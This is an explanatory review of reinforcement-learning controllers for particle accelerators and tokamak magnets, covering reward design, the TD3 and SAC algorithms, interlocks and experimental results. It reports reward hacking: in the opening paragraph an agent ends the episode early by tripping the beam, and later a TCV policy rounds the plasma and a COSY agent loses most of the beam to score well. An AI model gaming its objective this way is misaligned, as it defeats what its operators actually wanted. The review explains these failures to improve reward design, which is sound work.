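Designers often make every reward negative until the beam reaches its target, which teaches the agent to finish quickly. If each step has a reward of −0.3, an attempt that takes 5 steps has a return of −1.5 and one that uses all 40 has a return of −12. But if a beam trip ended the episode with no extra penalty, the agent could trip the beam on the first step, a form of reward hacking that would give a return of −0.3, better than almost any attempt to reach the target.

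*Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning* (Awal, Hetzel and colleagues, 2024) describes training an agent to give the beam a chosen position and width where it enters COSY, a proton and deuteron ring in Jülich, Germany. The first reward measured only position and width, and in early experiments the agent sometimes matched both while losing most of the beam on the way. The team then multiplied the score for position and width by a measure of how much of the beam got through, so the agent received little reward for placing the beam well if most of it was lost.

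A penalty for trips discourages them but does not rule them out. If the penalty is 10 and a risky step gains 0.5 on average when it succeeds, the step is worth taking whenever the chance of a trip is below about 5%. An agent that trains on the machine also learns about trips mainly by causing some. Constrained reinforcement learning instead caps the expected total violation, but still allows individual violations. According to Anzalone, accelerator teams have so far relied on penalties, action limits and resets after a violation, and none of their agents has a formal safety guarantee.

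### How an actor-critic algorithm learns

TD3, the algorithm used in the largest test described below, trains two kinds of neural network. The actor is the policy μ(s). A critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return if the agent takes action a after observation s and then follows its policy. Training adjusts the actor to choose actions with higher estimated returns.

The critics learn from past steps, which the program stores in a replay buffer and reuses many times. For a stored step with observation s, action a, reward r and next observation s′, TD3 computes a target

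y = r + γ min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)], where a′ = μ(s′) + noise,

and moves both critics' estimates of Q(s, a) towards it. Suppose the reward was −0.30 and the two critics put the return from the next step onwards at −2.0 and −2.4. With γ = 0.99, the target is −0.30 + 0.99 × (−2.4) = −2.68. A critic that had estimated −2.2 for the stored action would lower its estimate.

The targets come from the critics' own estimates, so if a critic overrates an action, the actor moves towards that action and the error can spread to other estimates. TD3 therefore uses the lower of two estimates and updates the actor less often than the critics, typically half as often. The small noise in a′ keeps a single spuriously high estimate from dominating. The program also calculates targets with slowly changing copies of the networks, so that the targets don't shift at every update.

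Soft actor-critic (SAC), a related algorithm, also rewards the agent for randomness in its actions. This keeps the agent exploring instead of settling too early on one way of tuning. Awal and colleagues used it for COSY.

### On the machine or in simulation

Some tasks are quick and safe enough for an agent to learn on the machine itself. Kain, Hirlander and colleagues tested agents with up to 16 adjustable settings at several CERN facilities. Anzalone reports that one of these agents learned to correct the beam's path on the electron line of the AWAKE experiment by adjusting 11 settings. Learning took about 350 iterations, or half an hour. Another agent, trained only in simulation, did as well on the same line and needed one or two iterations to bring the path within 2 millimetres (root mean square) of its reference.

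Training is much faster at the KARA storage ring in Karlsruhe. *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (2024) describes an agent that damps sideways oscillations of the beam with a small kick on every turn. Its policy runs on a special chip and responds in 2.8 microseconds. An episode lasts 2,048 turns, less than a millisecond, and the team chose that length so the agent would not have time to lose the beam. An untrained agent made the oscillations grow. The reward levelled off after about 50 rounds of training. With every reward and network size the team tried, the trained agents damped the oscillations faster than the standard filter.

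Most tuning is far slower, so policies such as the one at ARES are trained in simulation. *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (2023) compares the ARES policy with Bayesian optimization. Agents still need retraining, whether they were trained on the machine or in simulation. In later work at AWAKE described by Anzalone, agents tested weeks or months after training needed more steps or failed to converge, because the relation between settings and beam had drifted.

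### The Injector 2 campaign

Injector 2 is the first of the two cyclotrons at HIPA, where the safe Bayesian optimization tests took place. It accelerates protons from 0.87 to 72 million electronvolts. The beam passes through the same accelerating cavities, called resonators, on every turn. At lower resonator voltages, the beam needs more turns, and neighbouring turns lie closer together at the outer edge. A thin septum there separates the last turn from the rest, and when the turns are this close, a small error in the field can send beam into the septum.

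*First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) reports a campaign that ran there from 28 April to 8 May 2025, after one day of preparatory tests. Its first six authors work for Transmutex, a Swiss company that plans to drive nuclear reactors with similar cyclotrons, and the other four work at the Paul Scherrer Institute. Transmutex therefore has a commercial interest in the outcome.

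The team trained a TD3 agent in five configurations, with 60, 72, 73, 74 and 89 turns. Operators set up each configuration in the morning and optimized it at 2 milliamperes. The agent then trained at 20 microamperes, which reduced the beam power from 144 to about 1.4 kilowatts, so a lost beam would do much less harm.

The agent controlled 14 actuators: the current in the main coil, the voltage of resonator 3, and 12 trim coils that correct the field locally. The team had scanned the first two by hand to find ranges that left some room before an interlock. The observation also had 14 values:

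- the beam's phase, meaning its timing relative to the accelerating field, at eight probes
- two loss signals
- the extracted current
- the estimated number of turns
- the temperatures of the magnets and the bunker

#### The reward

The reward is a sum of three parts,

R = R_beam + P_trim + P_interlock.

The beam part combines phase errors and losses:

R_phase = [Σ wᵢ (φᵢ − φᵢʳᵉᶠ)²]^½

R_beam = −½ [tanh(R_phase / 10) + tanh(ΔI_loss / 30)].

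Here φᵢ is the phase at probe i, φᵢʳᵉᶠ its reference value and ΔI_loss the loss signal's rise above its minimum. The weights wᵢ are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the centre outwards, because errors near extraction matter most. The tanh function levels off at 1, so R_beam lies between −1 and 0. P_trim is proportional to the average size of the trim-coil currents and stops the agent from compensating for a poor main field with many local corrections. P_interlock is a large negative value after a trip.

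An attempt succeeded when R rose above −0.08. Haj Tahar and colleagues equate this with phase errors of about 1 degree and trim coils at less than 20% of their range on average. The printed formula doesn't quite match that description, because an error of 1 degree at every probe gives R_phase = √18 and a reward of −0.20, well below the threshold. The team probably divided the weights by their sum first, since the same error then gives −0.05, which fits the description.

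#### Waiting for the magnet

After a change of 0.05 amperes in the main coil current, the phase at the last probe took about 60 seconds to settle. The team shortened this to 10 seconds by overshooting. The software changed the current by 0.10 amperes, held it for 7 seconds and then set it to the intended value.

The figures fit a field that lags the current exponentially with a time constant of about 10 seconds. After 7 seconds, the field has completed 1 − e^(−0.7), or about half, of the doubled step, which equals the full intended step. The 535 steps that the agent needed at 72 turns took an hour and a half at 10 seconds each, plus the time for resets between episodes, and would have taken about 9 hours at 60 seconds each.

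#### What happened after an interlock

HIPA's own protection system stayed in place, and the team added a software layer that raised an interlock in any of these cases:

- a phase reading became invalid or went out of range
- a loss signal passed its threshold or became undefined
- the extracted current moved more than 20% from its nominal value

The software first restored the last valid action and changed it slightly at random so that the agent would not keep returning to the same bad spot. If the beam did not recover within a set time, a second interlock took control away from the agent. The machine then stayed in a safe mode until the extracted current had been steady to within 20% for at least 40 seconds.

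This logic limits how long a bad setting lasts. Unlike a safe set, it does not predict losses before a trial, so the low current and narrow actuator ranges protected against bad trials during training.

### Training times and trips

In the following table, convergence is the point after which the agent solved every remaining episode in 10 steps or fewer. The last column gives the operators' time and interlocks when changing the machine from the campaign's previous configuration to the one listed.

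| Turns | Active resonators | Starting point for training | Steps to converge | Hours to converge | Interlocks in training | Operators' change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3 | Random weights | 535 | 4.0 | 21 | – |
| 73 | 3 | Surrogate | 291 | 2.3 | 12 | 10 min, 3 interlocks |
| 74 | 3 | Policy from 73 turns | 1,117 | 5.8 | 51 | 9 min, 3 interlocks |
| 89 | 2 | Sources of the figures disagree (see below) | 114 | 0.9 | 0 | 47 min, 7 interlocks |
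| 60 | 4 | Random weights | 217 | 2.1 | 4 | 10 min, 0 interlocks |

Interlock trips became rarer with training but did not always stop. At 72 turns, the agent caused 18 trips in the 535 steps before convergence (one every 30 steps) and 3 in the 425 steps after it (about one every 140). At 74 turns, the rate fell from one every 23 steps to about one every 130. Losses at extraction ended far below the warning level of 30 nanoamperes in all five configurations.

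On these figures, the agent took 15 hours and triggered 88 interlocks, while the operators made four changes in 76 minutes and triggered 13. Haj Tahar and colleagues acknowledge that the operators were generally faster, but they don't see this as a contest. The operators had years of experience with the machine, whereas the agent often started with none. It was meant to learn a policy that could later hold the beam steady on its own, not to replace experts in setting up a new configuration.

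The interlock counts are only a rough comparison because the two jobs also differed in ways that don't all favour the same side. The operators' work included optimization at a hundred times the agent's beam current, where trips happen more easily, and the agent started from a configuration that the operators had already tuned. However, the agent's added software layer may have counted events that HIPA's own system would have let pass.

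Oddly, the agent was quickest at 89 turns and caused no interlocks there, although this configuration was the hardest for the operators and Haj Tahar and colleagues describe it as the most sensitive to small errors. The table lists one run per configuration, so luck may explain much of the difference between configurations.

### When earlier learning helped and when it hurt

The team hoped to save beam time by pretraining the policy on a surrogate. They built the surrogate from about 27 million archived samples covering 63 days of operation in 2023 and 2024. It predicts the eight phases from 21 inputs. On test data held back from the same periods, it explained 99% of the variance (R² = 0.99).

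At 73 turns, an agent pretrained on the surrogate reached stable high rewards within a few episodes, while one trained from random weights fluctuated more and converged more slowly. At 89 turns, the pretrained agent learned erratically, while the one that started from random weights converged in 114 steps without triggering an interlock.

The paper's text, including its conclusion, gives that account, but its results table marks the run with 114 steps and no interlocks as pretrained. The table entry is probably a mistake, because the text explicitly attributes the same figures to the agent without pretraining. The table also omits the slower of the two runs at 73 turns and the slower of the two at 89, so the campaign may well have had more than 88 interlocks.

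Haj Tahar and colleagues attribute the failure to beam dynamics that differed too much from the surrogate's training data. That may be only part of the reason, because the archive includes May to July 2024, when the machine ran with the same two resonators as at 89 turns, though perhaps at other voltages. The surrogate also predicts only phases, so a policy pretrained on it has learned nothing about beam losses, which are most sensitive to small errors at 89 turns. The surrogate's high test score was measured only on settings that operators had used.

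The 74-turn agent, which started from the policy learned at 73 turns, needed about 50 episodes to adapt and caused 51 interlocks, the most of any run. The only large difference in the resonator voltages between the two configurations was a drop from 401 to 371 kilovolts in resonator 2. The team attributes the difficulty to the smaller gap between turns near extraction. They didn't train an agent from random weights at 74 turns, so it is unclear whether the old policy hindered learning or the configuration was hard to learn. The one transfer they report therefore doesn't support their conclusion that starting from earlier policies substantially shortened adaptation.

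### Overnight runs and higher currents

The team trained the agent at 74, 89 and 60 turns, then left it in control for about 12 hours overnight with learning and exploration turned off. The software occasionally disturbed the settings to imitate drift. The agent restored the beam each time, and no interlocks tripped.

With the 74-turn configuration, losses rose slowly during the night, and half an hour of retraining the next day brought them back almost to zero. The team had tightened the success threshold from −0.08 to −0.06 for the other two configurations, and losses stayed low. Under the reward formula, the looser threshold allows about 1.2 nanoamperes more loss, all else being equal, so the agent may not have responded to a slow rise. But the configurations also differed, and the team ran each for only one night.

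These nights are better evidence for the paper's purpose than the training times are. But they lack a comparison night with fixed settings or an ordinary feedback controller, which might also have passed without an interlock.

The last test used the 60-turn policy at higher currents, without retraining. Each time, the software first moved the settings at random and the agent then had to recover the beam:

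| Current (microamperes) | Loss before (nanoamperes) | Loss after (nanoamperes) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 300 | 95.0 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 500 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 800 | 23.3 | 0.3 | 5 |

Haj Tahar and colleagues report no interlocks in these tests while the agent was in control, but above 300 microamperes some of the random resets tripped the beam before the agent could act. The reset procedure had used ranges that were harmless at 20 microamperes. The team then narrowed the ranges and limited the size of each step, which also made the agent's task easier.

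The highest current tested was 800 microamperes, a beam power of 58 kilowatts. The team's measurements show the beam starting to widen faster at around 1 milliampere, where the protons' mutual repulsion becomes important, so the test did not cover the harder conditions at full current. Transmutex's planned reactors would also need to recover from a failed resonator within a few seconds, but each step of this agent takes 10 seconds, and the team acknowledges that it did not demonstrate such a recovery.

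### Tests at other accelerators

The COSY agent trained entirely in simulation and then tuned the last 11 magnets of the line that feeds the ring. Nobody measures the incoming beam there during normal operation, so the policy receives the previous seven magnet settings and camera readings along with the present ones, from which it can infer how this particular beam responds. Each action could change a magnet by at most 15%, and no magnet could exceed 70% of its maximum current.

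On the real machine, the average error was 0.19 millimetres in the beam's position and 0.7 millimetres in its width, and the whole beam got through. Awal and colleagues also gave the agent and a human operator the same positioning tasks, using only the steering magnets. Both reached similar accuracy, but the agent took about 17 minutes and the operator about an hour. When the team removed parts of the method one at a time, leaving out domain randomization hurt the results most.

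At NSLS-II, an X-ray source at Brookhaven National Laboratory, the task is to keep the electron beam on its reference path with 180 position readings and 180 corrector signals. In *Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Orbit Feedback Control in NSLS-II Storage Ring*, Dong, Tian and Sun (2026) trained a policy on a model of how the beam responds to the correctors and updated the model once with data from the running machine. After the team knocked the beam off its path, the policy reduced the position error to about 1 micrometre, compared with about 5 for the standard method. Part of the gain may come from the updated model, since the team doesn't report giving the standard method the same update. The team lacked the beam time for a long run, so the evidence that the policy can follow drift comes from simulation.

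The longest record in regular operation comes from CERN's Proton Synchrotron (PS), which prepares proton bunches for the LHC. The PS splits each incoming bunch into three, then splits each of those in half twice, making twelve bunches. The first split needs three sets of cavities to act together, and small errors in phase or voltage leave the bunches unequal. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (Wulff and Lasheen, 2026) describes a system that adjusts two phases and one voltage.

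One simulated split took 3 to 4 minutes, while the PS can repeat the process every 30 to 60 seconds, so the team simulated about 60,000 combinations of settings in advance and trained the agents on interpolated results. One SAC agent learned to adjust the phases and another the voltage. The reward included a small penalty at each step, which shrank in stages as the bunches became more alike. It also gave +100 for reaching the target and −5 for leaving the simulated range. In simulation, this coarse reward worked faster than smoother ones.

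The agents alone were unreliable on the real machine because their input covered only the final bunches, and large phase errors show up clearly only earlier in the split. A separate neural network that took the whole process as input could detect large errors but was too imprecise for fine tuning. It estimated the phases to within 0.1 degrees in simulation but was off by up to a few degrees on real data, and operators tune the more sensitive phase to about half a degree. Wulff and Lasheen therefore used the network to make a first rough correction and the agents to refine it.

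Operators could run this system on demand from 2023. Since March 2025 it has also been available as an autonomous controller, which monitors the beam and acts only when the bunches become too unequal. In three months of data from LHC beams, it restored beam quality in fewer than ten steps each time, often in one. The voltage agent sometimes settled on a slightly wrong value, apparently because measured bunch lengths didn't match the simulated ones, so the team retrained it using only the bunch intensities.

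Any substantial change to how the PS splits its bunches would require new simulations and new training. Wulff and Lasheen regard this upkeep as a general drawback of learned controllers. They suggest that the machine's new beam monitors may allow the three settings to be separated well enough for a classical controller to tune them, which operators might prefer.

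## Controlling a tokamak's magnets with a trained policy

A tokamak's magnet controller has to send new coil voltages a thousand or more times a second, whereas the learned controller at CERN's Proton Synchrotron can wait 30 seconds or more between corrections. Trained policies have controlled the magnets on TCV, HL-3, DIII-D, EAST and EXL-50U, mostly for a few seconds or less per shot.

### The conventional chain

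No sensor measures the plasma's shape directly. Magnetic probes measure the field at points around the vessel, flux loops measure the magnetic flux through large rings, and other sensors measure the coil currents. A reconstruction code then searches for the distribution of plasma current that satisfies force balance and best fits these signals. From this distribution, the code calculates the magnetic flux ψ everywhere and then the plasma's boundary. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reconstruction takes 1 to 2 milliseconds and describes a policy that skips it.

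The boundary is a surface of constant flux, and many tokamaks use this fact in a method called isoflux control. Engineers choose control points on the boundary they want, and the error at point i is

eᵢ = ψ(Rᵢ, Zᵢ) − ψ_X.

Here ψ_X is the flux at the X-point, where the boundary crosses itself. When every error is zero, the boundary passes through all the chosen points. A plasma with an X-point is called a divertor plasma because the field there diverts escaping particles to target plates. A limiter plasma rests against a solid surface instead.

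PID controllers turn the errors into coil commands, which are often added to currents or voltages that engineers calculated in advance. On DIII-D this shape loop runs 4,000 times a second. A separate loop controls only the vertical position. It runs 20,000 times a second and estimates the position from a weighted sum of probe signals, without any reconstruction.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, call such controllers usually effective but laborious to design. Engineers base them on a linear approximation around one plasma, so a new shape needs new calculations and new tuning. A policy moves most of that work into training. How much of the chain it replaces differs between machines:

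| Machine | Policy's inputs | Coils it commands | Left to conventional control |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV | Raw magnetic signals and targets | All 19 | Plasma start-up |
| DIII-D | Raw magnetic signals | 18 shaping coils | Start-up; in some tests, the fast vertical loop |
| EAST | Errors from a reconstruction | Main field coils | Start-up, reconstruction, fast vertical coils |
| EXL-50U, first controller | Vertical position | Fast vertical coils | Everything else |
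| EXL-50U, second controller | Errors in current and position | Central solenoid and ten field coils | Start-up, fast vertical loop |

Networks can also do a smaller part of the calculation. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) demonstrates this on MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak, with networks that supply virtual circuits. Each virtual circuit is a combination of coil currents that changes one feature of the plasma's shape.

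### How fast a displaced plasma moves

Coils above and below the plasma stretch it by carrying current in the same direction as the plasma, since parallel currents attract. Halfway between the coils, the two pulls cancel. If the plasma drifts upwards, the upper coil pulls harder and the lower one more weakly, so the plasma keeps moving. Its motion induces currents in the vessel wall that push back, but the wall's resistance makes them die away. A small displacement z₀ therefore grows as

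z(t) = z₀ e^(γt).

The growth rate γ rises steeply with elongation, the ratio of the plasma's height to its width. Degrave and colleagues give γ for two TCV plasmas, and the other columns follow from the formula:

| Elongation | γ (per second) | Growth in 0.1 ms | Growth in 1 ms | Time from 1 mm to 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 150 | × 1.02 | × 1.2 | 26 ms |
| 1.9 | 1,400 | × 1.15 | × 4.1 | 2.8 ms |

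If a controller acted once per millisecond, the taller plasma's displacement would quadruple between commands. *A Novel Numerical Algorithms Optimization Method with Machine Learning Frameworks* (2026) reports that isoflux control with a 1-millisecond cycle on EXL-50U held the boundary to within about 2 centimetres on average but was too slow to suppress vertical displacement events. For this reason, tokamaks usually control vertical position with a separate fast loop, and several teams left that loop in place when they tested a policy.

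### The first policies on TCV

Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, trained their policies in the magnetic simulator FGE and ran them on TCV without further training. Each policy reads 92 magnetic and coil-current signals, along with the targets for that moment, and sets the voltages of all 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It has 50 microseconds to compute each command, so the network has to be small. The critic is used only during training, so the team could make it larger and give it a memory, which helped it infer the state of the plasma from the signals.

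Training used 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and usually took one to three days. The team varied the plasma's resistivity, pressure and current profile between episodes, and added the delays, noise and voltage offsets they had measured on TCV.

The first test took the plasma through the stages of a typical discharge. The policy raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 centimetres, created an X-point and then reversed these changes. The team aimed to keep the current within 5 kiloamperes and the boundary within 2 centimetres. Later tests tried harder shapes, including one with its D-shape reversed (negative triangularity) and a "snowflake", which has two X-points close together to spread out the exhaust. The errors are root mean squares:

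| Plasma | Current error (kA) | Boundary error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| ITER-like shape with beam heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Negative triangularity | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Snowflake | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The reconstruction used to measure these errors agrees with camera images only to about 1 centimetre, so the smallest errors are near the limit of what it can measure. In another test, a policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think a conventional controller could probably do this too, but only after a great deal of design work. They don't compare their errors with those of TCV's usual controller on the same shapes, so the results are stronger evidence of reduced design effort than of improved accuracy.

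### Coil currents and plasma states to avoid

Degrave and colleagues trained the policies to stay within limits by ending the simulated episode with a large negative reward whenever a coil current or the edge safety factor crossed its limit. They used the same method to keep policies away from plasmas that FGE simulates poorly, where good results in simulation would be weak evidence of good performance on the real tokamak.

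On the TCV tokamak, a power supply can stick at zero output when the current in its coil changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. The researchers added a penalty to the reward for currents near zero, and the policy learned to apply a higher voltage at each change of direction.

A reward can also specify too little. One policy, rewarded only for holding the plasma's position and current, made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. That solution is safe but useless to a physicist who wants an elongated plasma.

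Like penalties for beam trips, these can't rule out violations on the machine. Degrave and colleagues say their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and they recommend an interlock or a simpler fallback controller for a tokamak that can't tolerate some kinds of disruption.

### Tracking error and training time

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, set out to fix three drawbacks of the TCV policies: limited accuracy, steady offsets from the target and long training times.

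For accuracy, they changed the reward. The original reward for a boundary error Δ was

r(Δ) = 2 / (1 + 19^((Δ − g) / (b − g))), capped at 1,

with g = 0.5 and b = 5 centimetres. Any error below 0.5 centimetres earned the full reward, so the policy had no reason to improve further. With g = 0 and b = 2.5 centimetres, an error of 0.5 centimetres earns only 0.71. The team tested the change on a simple task, holding a fixed shape for one second, and ran one TCV shot per policy:

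| Policy | Error in simulation (cm) | Error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| Updated training, original reward | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Updated training, stricter reward | 0.18 | 0.86 |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but gave a slightly larger error on TCV. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the training range, and that the more precise policy may have been less robust there. Each policy was tested in only one shot, so the difference could also be due to chance. In either case, the simulator's errors had become larger than the gain from further training in it.

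A stricter reward for the snowflake shape cut the X-point error on TCV from 3.66 to 1.74 centimetres, compared with 0.27 centimetres in simulation. But the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. Its vertical oscillations had grown, and its boundary had begun to switch between the two X-points. The error figure covers only the period before control was lost, so it doesn't reflect the disruption.

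The steady offsets arise because the policy responds only to present signals, while a PID controller also uses the sum of past errors (its integral term). Tracey and colleagues gave the policy a similar input, the average error in plasma current since the start of control. The added input greatly reduced the offset in simulation, but they report no TCV test that isolates its effect.

Training was slow partly because FGE took about 2 seconds to simulate each 0.1-millisecond step, so a one-second discharge took more than five hours to simulate. A policy also had to get through the early stages before it could practise the later ones. The team split the discharge into three parts, then started some simulators directly in each part and ran others through the whole discharge. On the sequence from the 2022 paper, this cut training from about 40 hours to 10, and a policy trained this way worked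 as expected on TCV.

### DIII-D without reconstruction

DIII-D is larger than TCV, and its policy commands the choppers, the devices that regulate the coil voltages. Subbotin and colleagues trained it in NSFsim with soft actor-critic, which took less than 24 hours on 512 processor threads. Giving the critic the true boundary and noise-free signals roughly doubled the speed of learning. The policy received only measurements available in real time on DIII-D. An episode ended early if the plasma strayed more than 16 centimetres from its target shape.

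The reward combined scores for the boundary, the plasma's centre and the X-point. It used a soft minimum,

r = Σ rᵢ e^(−5rᵢ) / Σ e^(−5rᵢ),

which gives the worst score the most weight. Two scores of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.33, whereas their average would be 0.6. A policy therefore can't make up for a badly placed X-point with an excellent boundary.

On the tokamak, the policy ran 4,000 times a second and replaced the reconstruction and the isoflux controller. In shot 201381 it had control for 0.5 seconds, with the fast vertical loop still running. In the next shot the team extended this to 3 seconds, three times the longest training episode. *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues) adds that the team switched off the 20 kHz vertical loop one second after the policy took over. Control was no worse for the rest of the discharge,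 so the policy alone stabilized the plasma vertically for about two seconds.

In the same shot, however, the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall, although the plasma's centre stayed on target. The heating was stronger than in the shot used as a reference for training, and higher pressure makes a plasma expand outwards. The policy also commanded about 15% less total coil current, which left the plasma more room to expand.

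### Retraining for heated plasmas

The way the team simulated heating was probably the cause. To save computing time, they modelled only the heat from the plasma's own current. Each episode started at a random temperature, and the plasma then cooled, so the policy had little practice with a plasma that stays hot. Another policy from this group trained on a reference shot with only brief 2-megawatt bursts of beam heating. It kept control of a plasma under a steady 7.5 megawatts, but with larger errors, which disappeared when the beams were off.

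To train the next policies, the team took measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4, and held them fixed throughout each episode, so a policy had to control hot plasmas for as long as cold ones. On DIII-D, these retrained policies kept the boundary within 1.5 centimetres of its target and the centre within 1 centimetre. Changes in beam power and frozen fuel pellets shot into the plasma no longer visibly affected the centre.

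The retrained policies also used a different reference shot, fewer sensors and 2,230 starting states from 14 discharges, compared with 119 states from 5 discharges for the policy in shot 201382. More data alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the policy tested at 7.5 megawatts had trained on 1,898 states and still responded badly to heating.

Subbotin and colleagues measured the errors in 11 shots with the same target. For one of the two retrained policies, the boundary was off by less than 1.2 centimetres on average in most cases. The centre was off by about 0.25 centimetres horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and the X-point by 0.4 centimetres horizontally but as much as 4 vertically. The X-point's height depends on currents near the plasma's edge, which the training didn't control. All these figures come from the last 100 milliseconds of the policy's control in each shot,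 so they leave out the disturbance just after the policy took over.

Each policy also works with only one way of wiring the coils to their power supplies. DIII-D's staff can change the wiring between shots, though it usually stays the same throughout a day of experiments.

### Missing sensors

When a magnetic sensor breaks, an engineer can reduce its weight in the reconstruction code, but a policy that reads the sensors directly doesn't use that code. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a DIII-D policy to work with missing sensors. At the start of each simulated episode, they switched off each of 114 probes and loops with a probability of 30% and replaced its signal with its running average. They did not give the policy a list of the missing sensors. The policy also had to follow a new target shape every 0.25 seconds,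 drawn from 120 shapes in DIII-D's archive.

The paper's headline result is a mean shape error of 2.01 centimetres, measured in simulation on a single shape that was not in the training set. At the extremes of the machine's range, the simulated error was 3.5 to 5.2 centimetres. When the simulation switched off the 33 sensors that were out of use on DIII-D, the error averaged 4.1 centimetres over the 120 shapes. A policy trained for exactly that set of missing sensors reduced the error to 3.4 centimetres.

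The error depended on the dropout rate used in training. It was 5.4 centimetres for a policy trained with 10% of the sensors missing and 3.9 with 50% missing, though at 50% the policy lost the X-point altogether on some shapes. Dropout may not have been needed at all. In a separate comparison on the same 33 missing sensors, the paper reports an error of 4.0 centimetres for a policy trained without dropout. That is hard to reconcile with the poor result at 10%, and Sorokin and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

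The team also ran the policy in two DIII-D discharges. For comparison, they ran the policy and DIII-D's isoflux controller through the same tasks in GSevolve, a simulator built independently of the one used for training. Each cell gives the shape error and then the X-point error, in centimetres:

| Task | Isoflux, simulated | Policy, simulated | Policy, DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a fixed shape (shot 205576) | 1.87 / 1.04 | 4.50 / 2.76 | 3.41 / 6.91 |
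| X-point at 1.36 m (shot 205580) | 2.73 / 1.42 | 3.42 / 2.50 | 2.58 / 2.80 |
| X-point at 1.31 m (same shot) | 2.65 / 2.76 | 3.73 / 2.63 | 3.16 / 4.15 |

Isoflux had a lower shape error than the policy in every task. Sorokin and colleagues point out that engineers had tuned isoflux for this operating point, and they see tolerance of missing sensors as the policy's advantage. But they report no test of isoflux with sensors missing, so they haven't measured that advantage.

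Neither simulator showed the X-point error of 6.91 centimetres. One possible explanation in the paper is a constant offset in DIII-D's raw magnetic readings. Engineers have calibrated the reconstruction code to compensate for such offsets, but a policy that skips reconstruction receives the readings uncorrected. The plasma kept the intended type of shape in both discharges. No sensor failed during either discharge, and the team leaves mid-discharge failures to future work.

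### A coil-current trip on EAST

EAST, a tokamak in Hefei, China, has superconducting coils. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, Wang and Wang kept the reconstruction and replaced only the PID controllers that follow it. Their policy sends new voltages once per millisecond. It receives the flux errors at eight control points, two components of the field at the X-point and the error in plasma current. It also receives the errors from the previous 20 steps, because fields from the coils need more than 20 milliseconds to penetrate the vessel fully.

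In the first reported shot, the policy took over at 3 seconds and quickly reduced the errors. After 2.06 seconds, the current in one coil passed its safety limit of 12.5 kiloamperes and the protection system ended the discharge.

The training setup makes this failure easy to understand. In a superconducting coil with inductance L, ignoring its neighbours, the current I follows

L × dI/dt = V,

so a small constant voltage V makes the current climb steadily, with no resistance to stop it. The reward penalized sudden changes of voltage but not high currents, and the coil currents were not among the policy's inputs. Training also simulated only 2 seconds of control, so a slow climb might never have reached the limit there. Wang and Wang confirm that training had not covered excessive coil currents. The TCV policies, by contrast, read the coil currents and trained with limits on them.

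The team changed the policy's inputs instead of retraining it. They rescaled the X-point errors and passed them through a high-pass filter with a time constant of 0.7 seconds. The filter makes a constant error fade from the signal, so the policy stops correcting for it, and the coil currents probably climb less. An integral term would instead make the response to a constant error grow over time.

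The change worked but reduced accuracy. In one later shot the policy kept control until the plasma current had fallen to about 75 kiloamperes, when another coil exceeded its limit, and in another it completed the discharge. The error in the X-point field was 3.5 to 6.5 times larger in these two shots than in the one that tripped. The policy also held a plasma at 350 kiloamperes after training at 250, though the boundary error rose from about 2 centimetres to about 5. The paper's abstract reports better shape tracking than PID control, but its results include no PID figures.

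Wang and Wang call the filter provisional. Work on EAST has continued. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites a 2026 article by Zhang and colleagues on holding the plasma's shape there through large transient disturbances.

### Vertical position on EXL-50U

The policy that Xing and colleagues tested on EXL-50U does a much narrower job. It reads the plasma's vertical position Z and sets the voltage of the fast vertical coils. The reward at each step is the reduction in distance from the midplane,

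rₜ = |Zₜ₋₁| − |Zₜ|,

and an episode ends if the plasma moves 5 centimetres away. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final one. A plasma that starts 1 centimetre off earns +1 if it ends on target and −4 if it escapes, so the policy gains nothing by ending an episode early.

Xing and colleagues first compared controllers in a simulation where the target moved up by 5 centimetres and back within a quarter of a second. They designed the learned and model-based controllers on a model of one shot and tested them on a model of another. One of the controllers was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which calculates its gains from a linear model by balancing error against control effort. The table gives error as the integral of time multiplied by absolute error, which weights later errors more heavily.

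| Controller | Error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical coil voltage (V, root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.7 | 35.7 |
| Policy | 14.1 | 24.4 |
| Policy with integral term | 3.1 | 30.3 |
| LQR | 96.1 | 37.7 |
| LQR with integral term | 9.2 | 36.8 |

Without an integral term, the policy had twice the error of PID but used about a third less voltage. Adding the term gave the policy the lowest error of all the controllers, and it still used 15% less voltage than PID. The same change reduced LQR's error even more, by a factor of ten. Much of the difference between these controllers therefore comes from whether they correct a steady offset, rather than from how engineers obtained the rest of the control rule.

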